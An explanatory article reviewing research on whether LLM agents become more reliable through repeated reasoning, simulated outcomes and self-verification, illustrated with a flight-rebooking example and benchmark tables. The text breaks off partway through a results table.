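# Whether Simulated Futures and Self-Validation Make LLM Agents More Reliable

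## How an LLM agent branches, simulates outcomes and checks itself

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. In an LLM agent, the model pursues a goal by repeatedly reasoning about what to do, acting through software tools and reading the results. Agents write code, browse websites and handle customer requests, often without a person approving each step, and some of their mistakes cannot be undone. Developers therefore often have an agent reason through the same problem several times, predict what each possible action would lead to, or check its own conclusion for errors before it acts. Whether these procedures make the agent's decisions more reliable depends on which one is used and on what "reliable" means.

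### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message, which ends the turn.

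To compare the procedures, suppose a traveller is flying from Lisbon to Chicago with a change in Frankfurt. The scheduled layover is 95 minutes, but the Lisbon flight is 40 minutes late, which leaves 55. The agent can look up flight status, search for seats, change the booking and message the traveller. It has three options: keep the booking, move the traveller to an evening flight to Chicago with two seats left, or reroute through London and arrive the next morning. Either change permanently gives up the seat on the original afternoon flight to Chicago. In the plain loop, the agent requests the flight status, reads about the delay, reasons that 55 minutes may be too short, searches for seats, reads the results and decides.

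The practice of alternating written thoughts with actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Under its definition, an action, such as a status lookup, reaches the environment and brings back an observation, while a thought only changes the text that the model reads next. An agent that pictures the queue at Frankfurt's passport control is therefore still thinking and has not observed the queue.

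Yao and colleagues also hand-labelled a sample of failures by a model that is now long out of date, on questions that require combining several facts. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could also search Wikipedia. But reasoning errors made up a larger share of failures with search (47%) than without it (16%).

### Why two runs of the same model differ

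A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while at zero the software always takes the most probable token. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one different draw early on can change the whole line of reasoning. In one run on the Lisbon flight, the agent starts by writing that 55 minutes is tight and searches for seats. In another, it starts by writing that Frankfurt handles connections well, and keeps the booking.

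*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intentional randomness from randomness in the implementation, which remains even at temperature zero. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model given the same request for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which no single user controls.

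Rounding matters only when the leading tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation in token probabilities directly and found it much smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1 than for those between 0.1 and 0.9. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Models that reason at length encounter many such near-ties. With temperature at zero, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across 12 hardware and server configurations.

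A single run of an agent is therefore only one sample of what it might do. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which evaluates agents that fix software bugs, acknowledges that a success or failure may be due to chance when each bug is run only once, so it repeats part of the experiment. FutureSearch, which works on forecasting agents, used to get different probabilities for the same question an hour apart because of random variation alone.

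### Three ways of exploring alternatives

A branch is one of several lines of reasoning, or imagined courses of events, that start from the same point. When applied to an agent, "exploring alternatives" can refer to any of three procedures, which differ in what varies between branches.

**Repeating the reasoning.** The model answers the same question several times. The aim is to avoid what *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls the "prefix trap", in which a model that starts with a poor opening struggles to recover. A fresh attempt may start differently. The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced for step-by-step reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most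 frequent final answer. If ten runs on the Lisbon flight produce six votes for keeping the booking, three for the evening flight and one for London, the agent keeps the booking. The vote requires answers from a fixed set, because ten differently worded travel plans would each get one vote.

The main alternative to voting is best-of-N selection. The agent samples N answers, a scoring function rates each, and the agent picks the highest-rated one, even if few branches reached it. Best-of-N can therefore select a correct minority answer that a vote would reject, but it can also select a bad answer that the scoring function overrates, so the result depends heavily on where the scores come from.

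When an agent simulates outcomes, each branch is a different action. The agent lists candidate actions, writes a prediction of what would follow each one, and picks the action with the best predicted result. The world model is whatever supplies the predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state. The world model can be the agent's own LLM, a separately trained model, a program, or, where one exists, an exact copy of the environment.

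Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent on this plan. At each step the agent:

1. proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones;
2. writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page;
3. scores each description as task complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages over several simulations of the same action;
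4. executes the action with the highest average, reads the real page and starts again.

They simulated actions because many web actions are irreversible. An agent can reset a sandbox after a bad result, but it can't undo giving up the afternoon seat to Chicago. Suppose it simulates each option three times. Keeping the booking scores 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.5. The evening flight scores 1, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.83, and London scores 0.5 each time. The agent books the evening flight, although a vote among its lines of reasoning would have kept the original flight.

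Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, describe a simplified form of this kind of planner. The planner attaches a note to every candidate action. A scorer then reads the task history, the action and the note, and returns an expected rating between 1 and 9. The agent takes the action with the highest rating. Without simulation, the notes are blank. In the self-simulating version, a single model proposes the actions, writes the notes and produces the ratings, so the notes contain nothing from outside that model.

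**Writing out courses of events.** These branches differ in what happens in the world, whatever the agent decides, and are usually used to estimate a probability. *WorldFork*, a forecasting system Wen and Gui presented in 2026, turns a description of a public event into branching timelines with actors, constraints and possible endpoints, and assigns each path a share of the total probability. Their companion paper, *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, adds an explicit share for unresolved paths and a fixed rule for extracting the final forecast. For the traveller, the agent might write that the delay stays at 40 minutes and she makes the connection (50%), that it grows past an hour and she misses it (30%), or that the Chicago flight also leaves late and she makes it after all (15%), with 5% unresolved. The forecast gives her at least a 65% chance of making the connection. To choose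 an action, the agent still has to weigh the 30% risk of a missed flight against the certainty of arriving later.

### Three forms of self-validation

Self-validation is a model's judgement of reasoning or answers that it produced itself. This judgement can be a score. For example, after the agent finishes its plan to keep the booking, a further prompt asks how likely the plan is to work, and the agent answers 80%. Alternatively, the prompt asks whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes". The score makes a difference only if the agent acts on it, for instance by asking the traveller whenever it falls below 70%.

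The model can also choose among its own answers. In Universal Self-Consistency, one of the methods in the survey of parallel reasoning, the model reads all the candidate responses and selects the one most consistent with the rest. Unlike the vote, this method does not need identical answers, so the agent can use it to choose among ten free-form travel plans. Best-of-N selection is self-validation when the agent's own model scores the candidates. If a different model scores them, the selection relies on an outside check, which is a test whose result does not come from the model being examined.

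Criticising and revising a draft can produce an answer that no branch contained. The best-known version is Self-Refine, in which a model writes a draft, criticises it, rewrites it and repeats. For the Lisbon flight, the model might notice that its draft ignores passport control, which the traveller must clear on her way out of Europe's Schengen area, and move her to the evening flight. Rereading is enough in this case because the missing fact is general knowledge that the model picked up in training. If the airport had moved the Chicago flight to a distant gate ten minutes earlier, the model would need a lookup to find out. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper, traces many failures of such loops to using the same model as both generator and monitor.

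### What "reliable" can mean

Reliability has at least three measurable senses, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

Average success is the share of tasks that the agent completes, but the result depends on whether success is measured by decision or by whole task. When Chen and Chen gave a 27-billion-parameter model its own simulations in a text-based household game, the share of games it won rose from 81.3% to 90.3%, while the share of single decisions that were optimal fell by only 0.2 points.

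Consistency is the tendency to get the same result on repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistent failure scores 1 by design, since a user can at least plan around it.

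An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, about 80% of the trips for which it reports 80% confidence should work out. Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and success across the groups. They measure discrimination separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. If it succeeds on 80% of trips and reports 80% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help predict which trips will fail.

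Voting can make an agent more consistent without raising its average success. Suppose an agent with two possible answers gets one kind of trip right in 70% of runs and another kind in 30%. With a vote of five independent runs, the rates become about 84% and 16%. Average success stays at 50%, while consistency rises from 0.16 to about 0.45. Calibration may well suffer if the agent treats four votes out of five as 80% confidence on the trips that it mostly gets wrong. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) therefore distinguishes the chance that one random answer is acceptable from the accuracy of the most common answer. A self-scoring step can improve calibration without changing how many trips the agent completes, for example by lowering its confidence from an overconfident 95% to a realistic 50%.

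Real agents show the same unevenness. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. Accuracy rose over the period, but consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished, so the calibration and discrimination results also measure one form of self-validation.

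### Where the positions part

There are three views on whether these procedures make an agent more reliable. The first is that exploring several futures helps, because an agent that follows a single line of reasoning can commit early to a mistake, and a simulated mistake does no harm. The second is that a model can usefully check its own reasoning, because recognising a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one. The third is that only outside evidence helps, because branches, simulations and self-checks all draw on what the model already contains.

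The disagreement depends on three questions, all of which arise with the Lisbon flight. The first is whether ten runs of the agent would make different mistakes or all leave out passport control. The second is whether a written prediction of the scene in Frankfurt adds any information that didn't already inform the agent's first guess. The third is what determines whether a model that wrote a wrong plan will find the error when it rereads it.

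## The case that exploring several futures makes agents more reliable

Exploring several futures requires extra computation from an agent. The argument for doing so is that early mistakes in reasoning tend to persist and some actions can't be undone.

### How an early mistake spreads

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how well models recover from a bad start to an answer. The researchers picked ten competition math problems that a model solved only some of the time. For each problem, they kept the first 15% of one wrong answer and had the same model finish it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch. When parallel attempts exchanged short summaries along the way, the drop in accuracy for one 14-billion-parameter model shrank from 19.9 points to 7.8.

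Agents show a similar pattern over whole tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software engineering agents got their next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference is probably because errors cluster in hard tasks anyway. But the paper also classifies each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

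The final result may not look wrong, either. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) points out that a wrong early choice can steer every later tool call and still produce a coherent answer. Suppose the agent handling the Lisbon flight assumes at the start that the traveller won't pass through passport control in Frankfurt. Then the 55-minute connection looks comfortable, and the agent sees no need to search for other seats.

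He and Lim (2026) argue in *From Control to Foresight* that people who supervise agents also need to see alternatives. In their example, an agent proposes a cheap itinerary with a one-hour layover, and the user approves it without noticing the risk. If the agent had first simulated several itineraries, the user would have seen that the cheap one had a 30% risk of delay and that a safer flight cost $50 more. The paper doesn't test this proposal in an experiment, and He and Lim warn that simulations written by a language model may be too optimistic.

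### From voting to searching

The first strong evidence for branching came from self-consistency, a majority vote over sampled lines of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% by replacing a single line of reasoning with a vote among 40. They expected voting to work because different correct arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With a single line of reasoning, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered that the stops were 40 miles apart. Two sampled lines reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different arithmetic.

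Further tests suggested that the variety in the reasoning was responsible for the gain. With an older model, LaMDA-137B, a single line of reasoning solved 17.1% of the GSM8K problems. A vote among 40 runs that differed only in the order of the examples in the prompt solved 19.2%, while a vote among 40 sampled lines of reasoning solved 27.7%. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain. Answers with more agreement were also more often correct, so an agent could treat low agreement as a warning. If ten runs on the Lisbon flight split four, three and three, the agent has a reason to ask the traveller.

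Voting helps less on tests that models now nearly solve. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 20 lines of reasoning from Gemini 2.5 models and had a second model pick the most consistent answer. The smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 points on questions that combine facts from several documents. On a mathematics benchmark, the larger one went from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo considers this wasteful, and for most problems it is. Sampling did remove four-fifths of the remaining errors, though these were only a handful of problems. Voting fails when samples share the same wrong answer, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a model's wrong answers match more often when it reasons before answering.

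A vote combines finished lines of reasoning, so it can't correct one that goes wrong partway. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead had GPT-4 consider several options at every step. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A player who begins with 4 + 9 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. When GPT-4 followed a single line of reasoning, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

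In the tree version, GPT-4 proposed several next steps, rated each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and continued from the best five. It solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% for a single line of reasoning and 9% for a vote among 100 lines. Picking the best of 100 lines for each game, which requires knowing the solutions, would have solved only 49%, so the tree did more than select from answers the model would have produced anyway.

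Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, added simulated outcomes to the tree. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, their method, RAP, prompted LLaMA-33B to choose among possible moves and then, with a different prompt, to describe the arrangement each move would produce. The search repeatedly followed a promising sequence of imagined moves to its end and used the result to revise its estimates of how good the earlier moves were. On problems that need four moves, a single line of reasoning succeeded 2% of the time, and at least one of ten such lines succeeded on 7% of problems. RAP solved 88% with 20 rounds of search. On six-move problems, RAP solved 42% and the single lines solved none.

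Blocksworld is a favourable case, though, because its rules are simple and fixed, and part of the score came from counting how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement met. On GSM8K, the score came from the model's own judgements, and the advantage over voting was much smaller. RAP with ten rounds reached 48.6%, while a vote among ten lines of reasoning reached 46.8%. Adding a vote among RAP's answers raised its result to 51.6%. Branching seems to help most when the agent has a good way to tell which branch is going well.

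### Simulating an action before taking it

WebDreamer, the web agent that Gu and colleagues built, applies the same idea to websites, which are much less predictable than blocks. In one example, the agent is on a shopping site and has three candidate actions left after filtering: open "Office Products", open "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. It simulates two steps for each, predicting the new page and then imagining a further action there. The sequence that begins with "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks that category. It repeats this process on each new page until it decides to stop, reaches the step limit or keeps repeating an action.

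Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks each action based on the current page without simulating anything. Both used GPT-4o, which is long out of date, and failed most of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Websites | Tasks | Reactive agent | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | three self-hosted copies | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | live sites | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% |
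| Mind2Web-Live | live sites | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% |

In total, WebDreamer completed 118 of the 437 tasks and the reactive agent completed 88. The gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks, which on its own could be chance, but WebDreamer did better in all three comparisons. It was also slower, taking three to four minutes per task on VisualWebArena, two to three times as long as the reactive agent.

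On the self-hosted sites, a tree search agent actually clicked through the alternatives, and the software reset the site whenever the agent needed to go back. This agent completed 26.2% of the tasks, so imagined exploration achieved about 70% of the gain from real exploration. The comparison is rough because the two agents search differently. Tree search took 12 to 16 minutes per task, and it can't be used on live sites because the software can't reset them.

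Gu and colleagues also tested whether the simulations themselves mattered by replacing only the world model. With a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the world model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. After they trained the same model on 3.1 million examples of how web pages respond to actions, the success rate rose by four to five points on each benchmark and came close to that of the GPT-4o version on the live sites. The quality of the predictions therefore affected the agent's decisions.

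The second experiment was an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed. It tested whether WebDreamer did better simply because it compared several actions before choosing. The researchers removed the simulation and had the scorer rate the candidate actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this reranking did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. The researchers concluded that simulation is crucial. Chen and Chen offer another explanation, that a simulation helps mainly by restating what the agent already believes about an action. The ablation could not rule this out, because it removed that text as well. Success also fell without the filtering step, because simulating irrelevant actions mostly adds noise when the right one is obvious.

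WebDreamer still beat the reactive agent on Online-Mind2Web when it simulated two or three steps, but by less than when it simulated one. The model tended to imagine follow-up actions that suited the goal even when the predicted page did not offer them. In the Lisbon flight example, an agent might simulate the evening booking and then imagine choosing an aisle seat, although only two middle seats are left. Every option then appears to end well, so the scores no longer separate good actions from bad ones. This tendency would be a problem for any planner that has to predict failures several steps ahead.

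Later agents have used the same design. One of them, SimuRA, consistently completed more web tasks than an agent that planned without simulation, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how environments respond began to predict results in its own reasoning before acting. Its prediction accuracy on command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3% over part of this training. In one task, the untrained version misjudged the order in which a mail server checks recipients and routes messages, and it tried useless fixes until time ran out. The trained version predicted the order correctly and changed the right setting. This is only one example, and the training may also have improved the agent in other ways.

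Simulation may be less useful when an agent has good instructions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which adapted WebDreamer to desktop software and a newer model, reports that simulation helped little when agents had tutorials to follow. A tutorial already describes what each action leads to, so this result doesn't show how much simulation helps on unfamiliar tasks.

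### Using imagined steps to find real experience

An agent can also benefit from a simulation without trusting it. In Chang, Chandra and colleagues' *MENSA* (2026), the model writes its next action, followed by several imagined actions and results. The agent executes only the first action. It compares the imagined steps with stored episodes from its own experience and adds the most relevant episodes to its prompt. For example, if the model imagines pouring water into a cup, the agent may retrieve an episode in which it first had to turn on a tap.

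With GPT-4o-mini, MENSA scored 70.3 out of 100 on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science experiments. The best earlier method, SSO, which also learns from past episodes, scored 54.5. On a lava-crossing task from the game NetHack, MENSA scored 50, another method called Reflexion scored 20, and SSO scored 10.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the real episodes. With the smaller Llama-3-8B, an agent without stored experience scored 26.7 on ScienceWorld. Retrieving episodes that began in a similar situation raised the score to 41.4, and also using the imagined steps for retrieval raised it to 45.0. Three imagined steps worked best, whereas WebDreamer did best with one, probably because a search query only has to resemble a stored episode, so an inaccurate third step does less harm.

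### Branching while a tool runs

An agent normally stops reasoning while it waits for a tool. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Second Thought*, used this time to run four branches, all continuing from the agent's latest reasoning:

- Check lists assumptions that the agent hasn't verified.
- Recall brings back requirements from earlier in the task.
- Rehearse prepares responses to likely results.
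- Alternative drafts other strategies in case the current one fails.

While the agent waits for a seat search, the Check branch might produce a note that nobody has confirmed the queue at passport control, and the Recall branch might produce one that the traveller has a meeting the next morning. Each note has at most 25 words. When the tool's result arrives, the software stops the branches and appends up to five finished notes from each. The notes can improve only later decisions because the action is already under way. For example, a warning about the lost seat comes too late if the agent is already waiting for a rebooking to go through.

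Sun and colleagues tested three recent models on software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and bank customer service (τ³-bench). They also ran a compute-matched control, in which the agent had to continue a single line of reasoning until it had used at least as many tokens as the four branches. Technical restrictions prevented them from running this control for five of the nine pairs of model and benchmark.

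| Benchmark | Model | Plain agent | Longer single line | Second Thought | Average turns, plain → Second Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.7% | 49.3% | 52.0% | 56.2 → 52.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Qwen3.6-Plus | 52.0% | 48.7% | 51.3% | 57.1 → 50.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | MiniMax-M3 | 55.3% | – | 55.3% | 79.6 → 71.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 40.2 → 35.8 |
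| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.3% | 46.1% | 51.7% | 25.5 → 24.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | MiniMax-M3 | 49.4% | – | 59.6% | 44.6 → 43.1 |
| τ³-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.0% | – | 24.0% | 27.5 → 26.3 |
| τ³-bench | Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.7% | – | 19.8% | 26.1 → 25.9 |
| τ³-bench | MiniMax-M3 | 17.7% | – | 20.8% | 24.0 → 20.0 |

Most of these results show a gain in speed. The agent needed fewer turns in all nine pairs, but success changed significantly in only two. In a separate timing test on 50 software tasks, the median time fell 10.9%, from 257 to 229 seconds. When the researchers replayed turns without the notes, the agent wrote an average of 316 tokens of reasoning instead of 196, so the notes partly replaced thinking it would have done anyway. Because every branch has to read the whole history, the cost per task on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 66% to 182%, depending on the model.

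The two significant gains in success, 12.4 points for Qwen3.6-Plus and 10.2 for MiniMax-M3, both came on Terminal-Bench. Only the Qwen3.6-Plus gain has a compute-matched control. In that control, a longer single line of reasoning raised success by 6.8 points, more than half of the gain. Branching added the other 5.6 points, or five tasks out of 89. Second Thought also beat the control by 2.2 to 2.7 points in the other three pairs where the comparison was possible. These differences are small, but a larger reasoning budget can't explain them.

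A variant of Second Thought provides stronger evidence for branching. Sun and colleagues had the agent wait until all four branches had finished, which removes the speed advantage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then solved 56.7% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with about 48,000 tokens per task, while the longer single line solved 49.3% with about 54,000. The difference is 11 tasks out of 150, for one model on one benchmark. In the original setup, with the same model and tasks, most versions with only one of the four branches did about as well as the plain agent or worse.

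## The case that a model can usefully check its own reasoning

An agent that has produced several branches has to choose among them, and branching helped most where the agent could easily tell which branch was going well. The case for self-validation is that the model can often judge this itself, because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

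A model that seldom finds a solution to a problem can still recognise one if checking is easier than solving. For example, solving x³ − 4x² − 17x + 60 = 0 takes trial and error or a long formula, but checking a possible solution takes a line of arithmetic. Substituting x = 5 gives 125 − 100 − 85 + 60 = 0, so 5 is a solution, while x = 4 gives −8.

How much self-checking helps depends on how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a hard question right in 10% of attempts and keeps trying until an answer passes its own check. If the check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts, nine right and nine wrong answers pass, so the accepted answer is right half the time. If the check instead passes half of the wrong answers, 45 wrong answers pass along with the nine right ones, and accuracy rises only to 17%. The check multiplies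 the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two pass rates, so it doesn't improve accuracy if it passes right and wrong answers equally often.

Unsupported factual claims are much harder to check. Suppose the agent handling the Lisbon flight has written that passport control in Frankfurt takes ten minutes on weekday afternoons. To judge the claim, the model needs to know how long the queue takes, which it can't calculate. If it had known, it would probably have written the right figure. It might catch an absurd figure, such as ten seconds, but not a plausible wrong one. Other parts of the same plan are easy to check, such as whether 95 minutes minus 40 is 55, or whether the evening flight lands before the traveller's meeting the next morning.

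### Reasoning backwards from the answer

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a checking procedure for word problems. The procedure is easiest to follow on the earlier problem, in which a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end.

1. The model answers the question several times, which produces two candidates for the distance between the stops: 25 miles and 40 miles.
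2. It rewrites each candidate as a fact, such as "The stops are 25 miles apart."
3. The software hides one number from the original problem, and the model works it out from the new fact and the remaining numbers. This is repeated for each number, with ten tries per candidate.
4. The software picks the candidate that led the model back to the original numbers most often.

When the 20 miles before the first stop are hidden, the candidate answer 25 gives 60 − 15 − 25 = 20, which matches, while 40 gives 5, which doesn't.

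With a GPT-3 model of the time, the procedure raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 60.8% to 65.1%. Commonsense questions have no numbers to hide, so the model could only judge whether the statements fitted together, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points. An earlier GPT-3 model, which solved 14% of the GSM8K problems, gained almost nothing from the procedure on them.

The comparison overstates the benefit of the check, because the checking model had five candidates to choose from and the baseline had a single line of reasoning. A majority vote alone brought the stronger model to 78.0% on GSM8K, and adding the backward check raised this to only 78.3%. Weng and colleagues also tested the check on the 601 problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong candidates. It picked a right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random pick and 53.4% for a single line of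 reasoning at temperature zero. On these problems, the model was only slightly better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. The gap was wider on a set of simpler arithmetic problems (89.0% against 71.2%), but only 73 of those had both right and wrong candidates.

A backward check also can't show that an answer is complete. In the cubic equation example, x = 3 passes the substitution test even if the question asks for the largest solution, which is 5. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a forward check. The model lists the main claims in its solution, tests whether each follows from the problem and the earlier claims, and checks whether the solution answers the whole question. The system accepts an answer only if it passes both checks, and reruns both after any revision.

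Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, average accuracy was 45.6% before checking, 54.4% with the backward check, 61.4% with the forward check and 65.7% with both. The full system corrected 40.3% of the initially wrong answers and made 4.1% of the initially correct answers wrong.

These gains are hard to credit to self-validation alone, for two reasons. The model designs the checks and gives the verdicts, but it can hand calculations to mathematical software, so some of the evidence comes from outside the model. The checks also give the model more time to reason. With self-validation, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 22.9% to 70.6% when extended reasoning was off, but only from 50.6% to 66.5% when it was on. The model with the best starting score, a DeepSeek model with extended reasoning, stayed at 88.8%. Zou and colleagues capped the number of checking rounds but did not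 run a control that used the same amount of compute without self-validation.

### An agent that audits its own research

MiroThinker-H1, which the Singapore company MiroMind released in March 2026, checks its reasoning on research tasks. The agent searches the web, reads pages and runs code, sometimes for hundreds of steps, before it answers. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (Bai, Bing and colleagues, 2026) describes two verifiers that the team added to an earlier agent, MiroThinker-1.7.

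An agent normally takes the step its model rates most probable, so on hard questions it may repeatedly confirm its first guess. The local verifier works on single steps, prompting the agent to consider alternatives and get feedback from the environment before it continues. The global verifier organises the evidence collected over the whole run and, if there isn't enough, sends the agent back to fill the gaps or start another attempt. When the computing budget runs out, the system returns the answer with the most complete and reliable evidence.

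For the Lisbon flight, the local verifier might have the agent look up the current queue at passport control before searching for seats. The global verifier might detect that the plan to keep the booking relies on a half-hour-old delay report and request a new status lookup.

Bai and colleagues tested the local verifier alone on 295 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, while the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. The older agent could take 300 steps per attempt before discarding everything and starting again, so it apparently used several attempts on a typical question. The local verifier seems to have kept the agent out of dead ends. However, the researchers picked these questions because the older agent often failed them. If they used the same runs to pick the questions and to calculate the 32.1%,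 accuracy would probably have risen somewhat on a second try even without a verifier.

H1's developers did not test the global verifier alone. They credit it with a gain of 14.2 points on the full BrowseComp benchmark, from 74.0% to 88.2%, but this compares the older agent with the complete H1 system, which also includes the local verifier. The 88.2% score also comes from a run with four times H1's default computing budget. With the default budget, H1 scored 85.9%.

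These gains could have come from new searches or from better judgement of the same evidence. The researchers did not test this by giving the agent a fixed set of pages and comparing its answers with and without the verifiers. Better-chosen searches probably explain much of the local verifier's result, since its purpose is to change what the agent does next. But H1 also gained 9.2 points on a set of chemistry problems and 7.5 on olympiad-style science problems, where finding an obscure page matters less, so some of the improvement may have come from better judgement or from the additional computation. A majority vote among many runs of MiroThinker-1.7 would have been a useful control for the additional computation.

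The evidence from forecasting is weaker still. MiroMind's announcement of the release, also titled *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), presents three successful forecasts. On February 10, the agent predicted a gold price of $5,185 for February 25, and one source quoted $5,181 on the day. It also named the Super Bowl winner a month ahead, relying partly on betting odds, and the most successful artist at the Grammys three weeks ahead. MiroMind chose these examples itself and reported no score on a full set of questions.

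MiroFlow, MiroMind's general framework for building agents, has competed on FutureX, a public leaderboard for forecasts of future events. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that MiroFlow had an average rank of 5.67 over three weekly rounds in April and May 2026, while a competing system from the same paper averaged 3.25 over four rounds. The ranking covers MiroFlow as a whole, so it doesn't show whether verification improved the forecasts.

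### Training a model to judge its own answers

A prompt that asks a model to check its work relies on whatever checking skill the model already has, and it can make the model less accurate. In tests by Zou and colleagues, plain Self-Refine lowered the best model's accuracy from 88.8% to 83.5%. Defenders of self-validation respond that developers can train models to check their work better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a model to check its own answers through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first answered each mathematics problem eight times, and a program marked the answers against a reference solution. The researchers dropped problems that the model never solved and balanced the remaining answers so that half were right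 and half were wrong. The model then read a problem with one of its own answers and judged whether the answer was correct. It was rewarded only for judging correctly, not for solving the problem.

They trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way for 1,000 steps. For comparison, they trained one set of copies only to solve problems and another in alternating phases of solving and judging. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

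| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens per answer, solve → judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 → 1,227 |
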